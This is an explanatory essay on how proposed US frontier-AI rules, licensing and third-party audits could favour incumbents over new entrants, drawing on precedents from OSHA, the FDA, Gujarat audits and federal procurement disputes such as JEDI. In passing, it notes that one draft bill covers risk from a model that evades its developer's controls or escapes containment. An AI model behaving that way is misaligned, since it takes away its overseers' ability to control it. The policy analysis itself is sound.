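Finding a sponsor was often the hardest part for a newcomer. The usual route to FedRAMP authorization required a federal agency to support the application, and an agency had little reason to do that for a company it had never worked with. Large suppliers with government contracts could ask an existing customer. In 2025, a newer route called FedRAMP 20x dropped the sponsor requirement for simple, low-risk services and replaced much of the paperwork with automated checks.

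In August 2025 the programme announced that it would give priority to AI assistants that federal employees could use every day. To qualify, a service had to keep agencies' data separate and offer features that large organisations expect, such as single sign-on and usage analytics. Single sign-on and data separation are clearly connected to security, but usage analytics mostly help managers see how staff use the product. A company that already sells to big businesses would have all of these features, while a start-up with an equally secure model might have to build some of them before it could join the faster queue. That queue is a serious advantage only if other applicants face a long wait, such as a year.

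### When the government opened its list of laboratories

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, used to have a much more exclusive system. Employers could use certain equipment, such as electrical devices, only if a laboratory had tested and approved it, and several rules named Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual as the laboratories. Under those rules, employers could not rely on another laboratory's approval, even if that laboratory might have run the same tests equally well. MET, a smaller testing company in Baltimore, sued over this, and OSHA agreed to reconsider.

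In 1988 OSHA replaced the two names with criteria. Any organisation could become a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" if it had the right equipment and staff, inspected factories after certifying their products, was independent of the manufacturers and of employers who used the products, and had fair procedures for handling complaints. OSHA invited public comment on each application and recognised each laboratory only for the product standards it could test against.

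The new system still gave the two incumbents a head start. OSHA recognised UL and Factory Mutual automatically for five years, while other laboratories had to pass a full review first. In 1989, MET became the first of those other laboratories to be recognised. About 20 organisations are now recognised, including foreign-owned ones, so a manufacturer that finds one laboratory too slow or expensive can try another.

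UL remained a powerful competitor, partly because it had written many of the standards its rivals tested against, and opening up accreditation did not open up standard-writing. The effect on prices and accidents is hard to measure because electrical products and factories changed greatly over the same decades. The programme shows that a government can replace named certifiers with general criteria and keep a working system for more than 35 years. Doing the same for AI may be harder, because a laboratory can test a plug against a detailed, stable standard, but two AI evaluators may disagree about what to test.

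### Choosing a lenient auditor

The main objection to having many evaluators is that a developer can hire the least demanding one. This is called auditor shopping, and it doesn't require bribery. If clients move from strict evaluators to lenient ones, the average audit becomes less strict even if no evaluator changes its standards.

Car inspections in New York State show how competition for customers can make inspectors lenient. Private garages there test whether vehicles meet emissions limits, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The state limited what garages could charge, so they had little room to compete on price, and some competed by being lenient. Auditors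 of frontier AI developers would be more visible than garages and have more reputation to lose. But they would get most of their income from a few clients, so losing one would hurt them much more.

Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification of AI, thinks that licensing can solve the problem. It favours competing verifiers whose licences the government can revoke for poor work. This should work for faults that soon come to light, but less well for rare catastrophes, because a lenient verifier could approve dangerous models for years before one caused an accident. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act also needed records made at the time of each decision, and more independence for verifiers. Good records would help a regulator repeat part of a verifier's work and catch a lenient one before any accident.

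Private certifiers can miss fraud, as one did with medical devices in Europe. For years, manufacturers could choose among dozens of certifiers across the EU. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse held a certificate from the German firm TÜV Rheinland while using cheap industrial silicone in breast implants. It hid the silicone during inspections, which the certifier announced beforehand. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, and the EU later tightened its requirements for certifiers and introduced unannounced inspections.

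The stricter system then ran short of certifiers. Only about 20 had approval when the new rules took effect in 2021, far fewer than under the old ones. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, and certifiers had issued about 2,000 certificates. The EU responded in 2023 by letting devices with old certificates stay on the market until 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. The extension prevented shortages in hospitals, but a company with a new device still needed a certificate under the new rules. The EU had made it harder to be a certifier in order to protect patients, but this also gave established manufacturers some protection from competition.

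An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better way to make auditors strict. Each factory there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

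Gujarat got this result without reducing the number of auditors. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't easily tell how much each contributed, but all of them made auditors' income depend less on pleasing the factories they audited. A similar arrangement for AI would also help entrants, since an evaluator paid from a common fund could not give priority to its richest client, and developers could contribute to the fund in proportion to their revenue. Random assignment would be harder with only four or five evaluators, some of which might lack the skills to test a particular model or have worked for its developer. A regulator could still assign evaluators from those that were qualified and free of conflicts, and have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the tests.

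## Licences and approval before release

A developer can usually sell its model while an auditor is still writing a report on it or officials are still reading its safety report. A licensing law forbids release until an official approves the model, so a slow decision keeps it off the market even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

Suppose developers submit 16 new models a year and the regulator has enough staff to review ten. If developers only have to report their models, all 16 go on sale and nobody reads six of the reports. If they need a licence, ten go on sale and six wait. After two years 12 models are waiting, so a company that applies then will wait more than a year for its review to begin.

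### Silence as consent

A law can also set a deadline and treat silence as consent. If the regulator had 60 days to object, all 16 models would go on sale, six of them without a review. Similarly, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate each frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that such a check "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Under that rule a shortage of staff means some models are released without a safety check, whereas under a licence it keeps newcomers out.

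From 1938, American law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor. She kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. A busier reviewer might have let the deadline pass. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could be sold only after the FDA approved it.

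The law on new chemicals shows how the stricter rule can delay new products. Until 2016 a manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before starting production, and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. Congress then required the EPA to reach a decision on every new chemical. Between 2017 and 2022 the agency finished its reviews within the 90-day limit less than a tenth of the time, according to a 2023 review by the Government Accountability Office. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of older chemicals stayed on sale.

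### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. That July, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way to make developers comply. They listed licences to release or even train a model as one option, but thought licensing suitable only for the most dangerous activities and possibly excessive for the models of the time.

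In April 2024, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a framework that would have graded licences by risk. The developer of a low-risk model could have let anyone download it, while the developer of a riskier one could have offered it only to vetted customers. A start-up that failed to qualify for a general release might still have sold its model to hospitals or banks. The Senate bill that followed in December, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

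In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have required developers to take part in government testing before release, whatever their results. A new entrant could not have failed the tests, but it might have had to wait for a place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to adopt a lighter rule that would make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Any company can do this without anyone's permission.

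### Federal reviews under the 2026 order

The US has no licensing law for AI models, but on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit frontier models for review 30 days before full public release (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). The reviews assess "advanced cyber capabilities". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also describes them as voluntary. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* reports that for several days David Sacks, Elon Musk and others seemed to have lobbied successfully against the order.

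The same article quotes Rep. Lori Trahan's complaint that no federal agency had "clear authority to step in when something goes wrong". On paper, a developer can therefore skip the review or release its model against official advice. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless think the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Both can be true if companies treat an official objection as a veto. A company that sells to federal agencies or needs export permits has good reason not to annoy the administration.

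Informal approval can be harder on an entrant than a written licence. The entrant cannot look up the criteria, hold officials to a deadline or appeal against a decision, whereas the head of a large developer can call somebody at the White House. But a start-up that officials have not noticed can release its model without waiting for approval, which it could not do under a licensing law.

### The three bills in Congress

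Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Independent verifiers would assess advanced models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would decide whether to approve them. A model would stay off the market if no verifier would assess it, or if the regulator did not answer and the law did not treat silence as consent. An approval requirement also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If tests don't settle whether a model can help someone make a weapon, the regulator can withhold approval.

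In September, Schiff argued for legislation partly on grounds of fairness between companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the suggestion that independent monitors should work inside AI companies, and argued that only a law could require this of all of them. Without a law, a careless developer can undercut a careful one. But a law would also bind new companies that had no part in the voluntary arrangements it was modelled on.

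The revised FRONTIER Act would let developers release a model without prior approval, although the government could block a dangerous one. Under the July version, according to Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The government bore the burden of proof, so an entrant could sell its model unless the Secretary acted. *Congress moves at tech pace* described the July bill as "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers.

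An emergency order would still hurt a start-up more than a large developer. If the Secretary suspended one model for three months, a market leader with five others would lose some of its sales, but a start-up with a single model would lose all of its sales. A fast hearing would therefore matter more to the start-up, whatever the legal standard.

The July bill also required the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, to report to Congress every year on the market for verifiers. These reports could reveal a shortage before it shut out many small developers. But the bill did little to establish the office that was to license the verifiers, as the title of *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* indicates. If that office were understaffed, it could itself cause a shortage.

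The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This is close to a licensing requirement, even if developers don't formally apply for a licence. A start-up could have to wait for testing before its own engineers could use a new model.

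The draft would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it uses to develop them. This power could affect entrants more than any test. Suppose the leader trains models with 10^27 operations and an entrant with 10^26, and neither may more than triple its compute in a year. After three years of tripling, each uses 27 times as much as before, and the leader still uses ten times as much as the entrant. A ceiling of 10^27 for everyone would slow the leader and let the entrant catch up. Because companies would specify their own limits under the draft, CAISI could accept a faster rate from a company that was behind.

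Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, given the pace of AI progress. It would also give start-ups time to prepare.

The sponsors are still asking for comments. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, they promised due process as well as strong oversight, and Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer might need federal approval and still have to satisfy California, New York and Illinois. A large legal department can handle that more easily than a small one. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*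 that Senate negotiators considered a different bargain in September, with a draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's leaked draft is furthest from a licence. A developer would not need permission to release a model, and the government could block one only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Private evaluators, paid by the developers, would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment if they found such a risk.

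The department could not then stop the model on its own authority. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. Hashim explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. No official could refuse a release, so a developer would not need to appeal against a refusal.

This draft would burden an entrant the least of the four texts. No one could delay the release of its model, and evaluators could certify themselves, so audits should be cheap. Safety advocates object to these features. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Hashim concedes that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good provisions on companies' security and on what to do when a model escapes containment.

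The draft could still favour incumbents once a case reached court. The judge would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Blocking a model with 100 million users would disrupt far more people than blocking one with 50,000, so the judge would have more reason to spare the incumbent's model, even if the two were equally dangerous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving a model on the market. Adding that instruction would help to correct this, because a dangerous model with more users can often do more damage.

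Anthropic's reasons for the draft may have little to do with competitors. Hashim notes that the administration had targeted the company and quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about weak enforcement against everyone. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

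| Text | Must the developer wait for approval? | Who tests the model | What keeps a model off the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | No, but the order asks for 30 days' notice | The government, if the developer agrees | Nothing in the order itself |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent verifiers | The lack of an approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No | Independent verifiers | A government decision to block it |
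| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Not formally, but the model must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet the standards, or the Commerce Secretary's decision |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Evaluators who certify themselves | A court order that the Commerce Department requests |

### Objections to licensing

David Sacks, who fought the June order, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This suspicion is most serious for licensing rules, because they let officials decide who may compete. A company with influence over those officials could gain an advantage without a clause written in its favour if they processed its application quickly and examined everyone else's more thoroughly.

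Officials may favour familiar companies without any such influence. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter modelled a regulator that learns about products as it reviews them and cares about its reputation. This regulator can favour established producers even if it wants nothing from them, partly because it knows more about them and so is less likely to make an embarrassing mistake.

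Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson objected to licensing itself in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). Under licensing, companies must ask permission before they launch a product, and the public never sees the products that nobody launched. Critics of licensing often cite American airlines. Between 1938 and 1978, federal regulators did not admit one new company to the main long-distance routes. But those regulators were judging whether the public needed another airline, and safety was certified separately. After Congress abolished the economic test in 1978, new airlines such as People Express entered, still with safety certificates, and flying continued to get safer. The airline example is therefore better evidence against economic criteria in a licence than against safety licences.

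Guha and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubted that a government could run an AI licensing system well. A licensing office needs a reliable test of whether a model is safe and staff who can apply it, and both were scarce. They also warned that pursuing one aim of AI policy can harm another, as when a safety licence reduces competition. An office without a good safety test may instead judge applicants by what it can check, such as their size, paperwork and record, all of which favour incumbents.

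Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licences would not keep dangerous models from people who intend harm, because training is getting cheaper and those people won't apply. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market, so that one flaw could affect many more people. If 900 million people are split equally among three licensed models, a trick that defeats one model's safeguards affects 300 million of them. With 30 models it affects 30 million, unless the same trick works on several.

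This objection is somewhat weaker now for the very largest models, which still cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but not for the models that follow a year or two later. Licensing can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, which is useful if defenders use the time to repair software or stockpile vaccines. If the licensing requirement stays in force once everyone can download an equally capable model, it only protects the companies that hold licences.

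### The case for licensing

Supporters of licensing point out that a developer doesn't bear all the harm a disaster causes. Anderljung and colleagues added that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that nobody yet knows how to make a released model reliably safe, and that models can spread quickly. They conceded that strict regulation might concentrate power over AI in a few hands, but still thought some intervention was necessary.

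Whether approval is needed before release depends on whether the developer can take the model back. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, an emergency order can stop it within hours, so a power to issue such orders, like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, may be enough. If anyone can download the model, an order comes too late. That is a good reason to require approval only for downloadable models with dangerous capabilities. But such a rule would burden many challengers most, because publishing a model for free download is one of the cheapest ways for a new company to win users from the market leaders.

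*Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador's plan for approving frontier models, covers only the largest projects and requires approval before a large training run and again before release. Approval before training adds a second wait, but it can also save an entrant money. If a regulator is going to refuse a company because its security is poor, the company would rather know before it spends $56 million on computing. Salvador lists filtering out safe models early and keeping the burden of the process down among the main difficulties of making approval work.

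Others want binding rules because they don't trust companies to write their own. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory standards. This could also help entrants, who would not have to meet standards that their competitors had written.

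A licence can also give an unknown company credibility. Small biotechnology firms regularly get new drugs approved, and doctors who have never heard of these firms prescribe their drugs because they trust the FDA. An application with clinical data costs more than $4 million in fees, but Congress allows companies with fewer than 500 employees to have the fee for their first application waived. The trials cost far more, however, and many small firms sell themselves to a large one before finishing them. AI licensing might work the same way, with start-ups inventing new methods and then selling themselves to incumbents.

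### When only a few firms can hold a capability safely

Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations, and only three companies can protect it from theft. A licence that admits only those three is serving its purpose, but a fourth company should still be able to qualify by improving its security. American laboratories that want to keep anthrax must register with a federal programme that inspects their security and vets their staff. More than 200 organisations have registered to hold anthrax or other dangerous agents, and a laboratory can register without having held them before. An AI start-up might meet its security requirements by keeping its model in a rented data centre that has passed inspection. However, several companies that own such data centres also develop AI models, so the start-up might have to trust a competitor unless a neutral provider offered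 the service.

The licence should also cover only the dangerous capability. The fourth company might remove that capability from its model, or train a model without it, and sell that model for translation or teaching. If the licence covered every model above a certain size, the three companies would face no competition in translation and teaching either, where a theft would do little harm.

A harder problem arises when each additional company that holds a model adds to the danger. Suppose that each of the three companies has a 1 per cent chance of having the model stolen in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is about 3 per cent, and a fourth, equally careful company would raise it to 3.9 per cent. If a theft would do $100 billion of damage, the fourth company adds nearly $1 billion a year in expected harm. A regulator could reasonably refuse it a licence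 if the added competition would benefit customers by less than that.

Governments have accepted a limit of this kind for smallpox. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the live virus, and no other can qualify however secure it is. This does little harm to competition, because neither laboratory depends on the virus for its income. AI companies would make a great deal of money from an exclusive licence, so limiting their number would require rules on the prices and terms for others to use their models.

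If the added risk is a reason against licensing a fourth company, it is also a reason against licensing the third, which adds almost exactly as much. A regulator that limits the number of licences and always renews the existing ones protects their holders because they arrived first, even after a newcomer has become better at guarding the model. The regulator could instead let licences expire after a few years and give them to the applicants that can show the best security. This would limit the number of holders just as well without reserving places for incumbents.

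## Procurement law on specifications written for one bidder

Government purchasing officials often have a favourite supplier, and they can write a specification that only that supplier meets without naming it. An agency that wants a particular truck, for example, can require an engine of exactly 6.7 litres and a cab 2.41 metres wide if no other truck has both. Contractors call this a wired specification. An official can also exclude other bidders by accident, by describing the truck the agency already owns. Procurement law has had decades to develop ways to tell a wired or careless requirement from a necessary one.

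### The American rule and the order of proof

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 allows a federal agency to put restrictive conditions in a call for bids "only to the extent necessary to satisfy the needs of the agency", or where another law authorises them. A requirement that limits competition more than the agency's need justifies is "unduly restrictive". In 2025 the government began rewriting its purchasing regulation to cut rules that no statute requires, but this rule is in two statutes, one for the armed forces and one for civilian agencies.

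A company can complain to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which decides disputes over federal contracts, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. GAO normally decides within 100 days, and the contracting agency usually can't award the contract in the meantime. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply.

A company that spots a flaw in the requirement must object before bids close and cannot wait until it has lost. The agency then has to show that the requirement is reasonably necessary, since the agency wrote it and should know why. GAO or the court tests that explanation, which in GAO's usual words must "withstand logical scrutiny", but does not decide what it would have bought itself. A company that merely disagrees with a reasonable explanation loses.

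GAO's *SPARC JV, LLC* (2026) concerns a dispute over Navy training courses. Bidders had to have managed at least ten employees covered by federal wage rules at one time. After SPARC, a small company, objected, the Navy cut the number to five and wrote down its reasons. An earlier contractor with little experience of negotiating with unions had lost skilled staff and fallen behind, and the smallest job under the old contract needed five such employees. The Navy also argued that a company can improvise with one or two such employees but needs proper systems for pay, leave and grievances once it has five. SPARC protested again, saying that the legal duties are the same for one employee as for many. GAO sided with the Navy in June 2026, partly because SPARC had not suggested a better way to set the number.

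### Reasons that did not fit the requirement

In May 2017 the US Forest Service sought bids for aircraft to drop fire retardant on wildfires. Its earlier calls for bids had set a minimum tank size, but a footnote in this one added a maximum of 5,000 gallons. Global SuperTanker, a small Colorado company, had a Boeing 747 that carried up to 19,200 gallons. The company said only one competitor, 10 Tanker, also flew aircraft above the limit. The Forest Service said very large aircraft were unsuitable for the first attack on a fire.

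In *Global SuperTanker Services, LLC* (2017), GAO upheld the company's protest. The Forest Service could produce no document showing who had chosen the limit that excluded the company's 747, when or why. It argued that very large aircraft were unsuitable for a first attack on a fire, but its call for bids also covered later stages. None of the four studies it cited had examined that claim, and the latest recommended a fleet that included very large aircraft. The Forest Service had itself sent 10 Tanker's aircraft on first attacks, and 10 Tanker's missions for it had risen from 264 in 2012 to 512 in 2016. It also cited two accidents at airbases, but its own investigators had found its staff wholly to blame for one and 75 per cent to blame for the other. Listing a 747 would cost the Forest Service nothing, because it paid for an aircraft only when it called one out.

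One of the Forest Service's reasons was circular. It said that very large aircraft needed a smaller plane to lead them to the fire, and that lead planes were scarce. Global SuperTanker replied that the need for a lead plane depended on the pilot's qualifications, and that its pilots lacked the Forest Service's rating only because the company had no Forest Service contract. The Forest Service conceded that the need depended on qualifications, but said its policy was to require lead planes for all very large aircraft. GAO recommended that the agency determine and document its needs, then rewrite the requirement. That gave the company a chance to compete but no guarantee of work, and it closed in 2021.

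An agency may also have to justify a criterion that lowers a bidder's score without disqualifying it. In GAO's *Wilson 5 Service Company, Inc* (2024), the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, wanted one company to maintain 17 sites in Georgia. It would mark a bidder down unless its past projects included two buildings at least 200 miles apart under a single contract. Wilson 5 already maintained four of the sites, but under several contracts, and no two were more than 196 miles apart.

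GSA chose 200 miles because seven of the 17 sites were farther than that from Savannah. But the other ten were closer, and some sites were only 43 miles apart. The agency could not explain why 196 miles was worse than 200, or why looking after several buildings under one contract was better preparation than doing so under several contracts at once. GAO sustained both complaints. It rejected a third, about GSA's plan to leave the most important factor until a second round, because every bidder could advance to it. The criteria hurt a company that already had some of the work, so they were probably careless rather than written for one bidder.

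When the Army sought a company to clear unexploded bombs and shells at Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, it counted a bidder's experience only if the bidder had gained it as the main contractor or in a joint venture. The Army was concerned that a main contractor might win by relying on a subcontractor's experience and then not use that subcontractor. But the rule also excluded work the bidder itself had done as a subcontractor. A company that had cleared the same ground at Fort McCoy as a subcontractor would have received no credit, which GAO's *AES UXO, LLC* (2020) called "an irrational result". Small companies often start as subcontractors, so a rule like this discounts the experience they are most likely to have.

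### Certificates demanded too early

A reasonable requirement can still be unlawful if it applies too soon. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted a company to run a call centre for its student visa programme. ICE first asked for a level 1 certificate under CMMI, a scale from 0 to 5 for how well an organisation manages its work. In January 2022, five days before proposals were due, it raised the requirement to level 3 and extended the deadline by a week. Of the 38 companies that had said they wanted to compete, only 14 had told ICE they held a level 3 certificate.

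Insight Technology, one of the bidders, objected to the level 3 requirement and to its timing. In *Insight Technology Solutions, Inc* (2022), GAO accepted the level because the call centre's work changed constantly, the contractor would have to suggest improvements, and ICE had explained that level 3 companies were better at finding and fixing problems. The previous contract had required only level 1, but GAO judges each purchase separately. Insight also argued that an international certificate, ISO/IEC 20000, covered the same ground. GAO rejected this argument because Insight gave too little detail to show that the certificate met ICE's needs.

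Insight won its challenge to the certification deadline. ICE said that it could not risk reaching the award without a certified company and did not want to depend on a certifier's timetable. But it needed the better management expected from certification only once the call centre was running. GAO recommended that ICE accept the certificate at award or at the start of work, whichever suited its needs.

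Agencies may ask for proof sooner when they have a use for it. In an earlier case, GAO let an agency buying computer equipment require a certificate with the proposal, because the agency feared tampering with stock that might already be moving through the winner's supply chain. In another, the Navy needed airworthiness documents early to check that aircraft were safe. Coulson Aviation objected to having to show proof of its safety certificates at an inspection before the award of a firefighting contract, but GAO (2015) denied part of its protest and dismissed the rest.

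### Advantages that an incumbent may keep

The law does not require an agency to offset the advantage an incumbent gains from experience. In GAO's *Flight Support, Inc* (2019), the Navy wanted a company to fly jets that imitate enemy aircraft in training, under a contract worth about $200 million. The Navy would rate a bidder's past contract "very relevant" only if it was worth at least $25 million and involved electronic warfare and flying jets at least 100 nautical miles from land in support of the military. Flight Support complained that only the incumbents could meet this definition.

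Flight Support lost. Even a "dispositive advantage" for incumbents is no ground for objection, because a contractor that has done the same work well is less likely to fail. The Navy did not require the top rating, so others could still bid and win. Wilson 5 had also complained about losing marks, but in that case GSA could not explain its criteria, whereas the Navy could. The Navy based its lower experience threshold of $1.8 million, less than 1 per cent of the new contract's value, on the size of recent orders. Flight Support wanted a threshold of $1.5 million, apparently because none of its past contracts reached $1.8 million.

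Flight Support also wanted credit for its employees' experience. The Navy counted only the company's own experience, explaining that few people in the industry were qualified and that staff may leave. GAO accepted this explanation. The rule hurts a new company founded by people who recently left an established one, because their earlier work counts only as their old employer's experience. It also helps an established company that has lost its best people.

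Agencies get more latitude when lives are at risk. GAO gives considerable deference to an agency's technical experts on human safety, according to PubKGroup, a procurement news service. PubKGroup's *Protester Claimed Agency Needlessly Bundled Ancillary Services into Sole-Source Contract* reports that GAO also let the Forest Service buy fire retardant and related services together from one company because of public safety. GAO denied Construction Helicopters' protest over the terms of a contract for firefighting helicopters because the company had not shown that the terms were impossible to meet or that the Forest Service's judgement was otherwise unreasonable. But the Forest Service lost a case against Global SuperTanker, whose aircraft also fought fires, because the agency had almost nothing GAO could defer to.

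### The Pentagon's JEDI contract

The largest dispute of this kind was over the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), the Pentagon's plan to buy cloud computing from a single company for up to ten years and $10 billion. The Pentagon published its final requirements in July 2018. A bidder had to pass seven tests, called gates, before officials would evaluate the rest of its proposal.

Gate 1.2 required bidders to have at least three existing data centres in the United States, each at least 150 miles from the others, so that the service could continue if one failed. Each had to run services that held a FedRAMP security authorisation at the "Moderate" level when the company submitted its proposal. Gate 1.1 required the Pentagon's expected use to be less than half the use of the bidder's commercial cloud. Bidders had to prove this with figures for January and February 2018, before the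 Pentagon published its first draft of the gates in March.

Four companies submitted proposals. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft passed all the gates, and IBM failed Gate 1.2. Oracle failed Gate 1.1, partly because the Pentagon's storage came to 50.79 per cent, above the limit of 50 per cent. Oracle also conceded that it lacked the authorisation required by Gate 1.2. After GAO denied its protest, Oracle took the case to the Court of Federal Claims.

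Oracle had evidence that the Pentagon wanted few bidders. A planning document listed an unexpected number of proposals and long protests as risks, and described the gates as a way to reduce them. A Pentagon lawyer working on the project told colleagues that "if multiple cloud providers can meet the metrics, then we don't get to one". Oracle also argued that the Pentagon must have known that only AWS and Microsoft could pass Gate 1.2.

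In *Oracle America, Inc. v. The United States*, the trial judge, Bruggink (2019), still upheld Gate 1.2. Three days before the final requirements came out, a Pentagon official had explained in a memorandum that FedRAMP Moderate was the department's minimum security standard for its least sensitive data. The winner would have 30 days after the award to meet a stricter standard, and a company that could not meet FedRAMP Moderate had little hope of meeting the stricter one. In the judge's view, the department could want to avoid a flood of unqualified bids and also have a real concern about security. The 30-day deadline also distinguishes this case from the ICE call centre case, where the agency could not identify anything it needed before the work began.

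Oracle then relied on a separate statute, which requires the Pentagon to justify certain kinds of quality test in writing before making bidders pass them. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in these cases, had ruled against the Army under that statute in 1999. The Army would accept hangar doors only from an approved manufacturer or one with ten similar door systems that had worked well for at least five years. That requirement concerned other projects, whereas Gate 1.2 concerned the data centres the Pentagon might actually use. On appeal, Bryson (2020), in *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States*, compared Gate 1.2 to requiring an airline to have enough certified pilots when it bids for an urgent military transport contract. The trial judge also thought Oracle had raised the argument too late, because bids had already closed.

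Oracle won one argument, but it did not change the result. Federal law bars the Pentagon from awarding a contract of this type worth more than $112 million to a single company unless an exception applies. The official who approved JEDI relied on an exception for contracts that fix the price of every service. Both courts found that this exception did not apply, because the Pentagon planned to add services that did not yet exist. But they concluded that the Pentagon would have kept Gate 1.2 even with several winners, so Oracle would still have been excluded.

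A company that fails one valid criterion therefore cannot win by proving that another is invalid, so the trial judge did not decide whether Gate 1.1, the closest thing in the case to a minimum size requirement, was lawful. Only a company that already had a huge cloud business could pass it, and it used figures from January and February, which nobody could change after reading the draft in March. The Pentagon said it chose those months to prevent bidders from manipulating their figures, and that it needed a supplier with spare capacity for a war and enough other customers to keep the service improving.

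Oracle's last argument concerned conflicts of interest. Deap Ubhi, a former AWS employee, worked on the early planning for seven weeks in 2017 while he was arranging to return to AWS. He gave the Pentagon a false reason for stepping aside, that Amazon might do business with a company he had founded. Victor Gavin, a Navy official, attended a meeting on JEDI's purchasing strategy after he had accepted a job at AWS. The Pentagon's contracting officer found that both had broken a conflict-of-interest rule, though the department's inspector general later concluded that Gavin had followed ethics advice and had not violated ethical standards.

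The contracting officer also found that neither man had affected the requirements. More than 70 people had worked on JEDI, and officials settled the gates and the choice of a single supplier months after Ubhi had left. Gavin had argued for several suppliers, which would not have favoured AWS. Bruggink wrote of a "constant gravitational pull on agency employees by technology behemoths", but found the contracting officer's investigation thorough and accepted its result. Oracle argued on appeal that a criminal conflict of interest should cancel a contract even if it had no effect. Bryson rejected this argument because earlier decisions required a causal link between the wrongdoing and the contract's terms.

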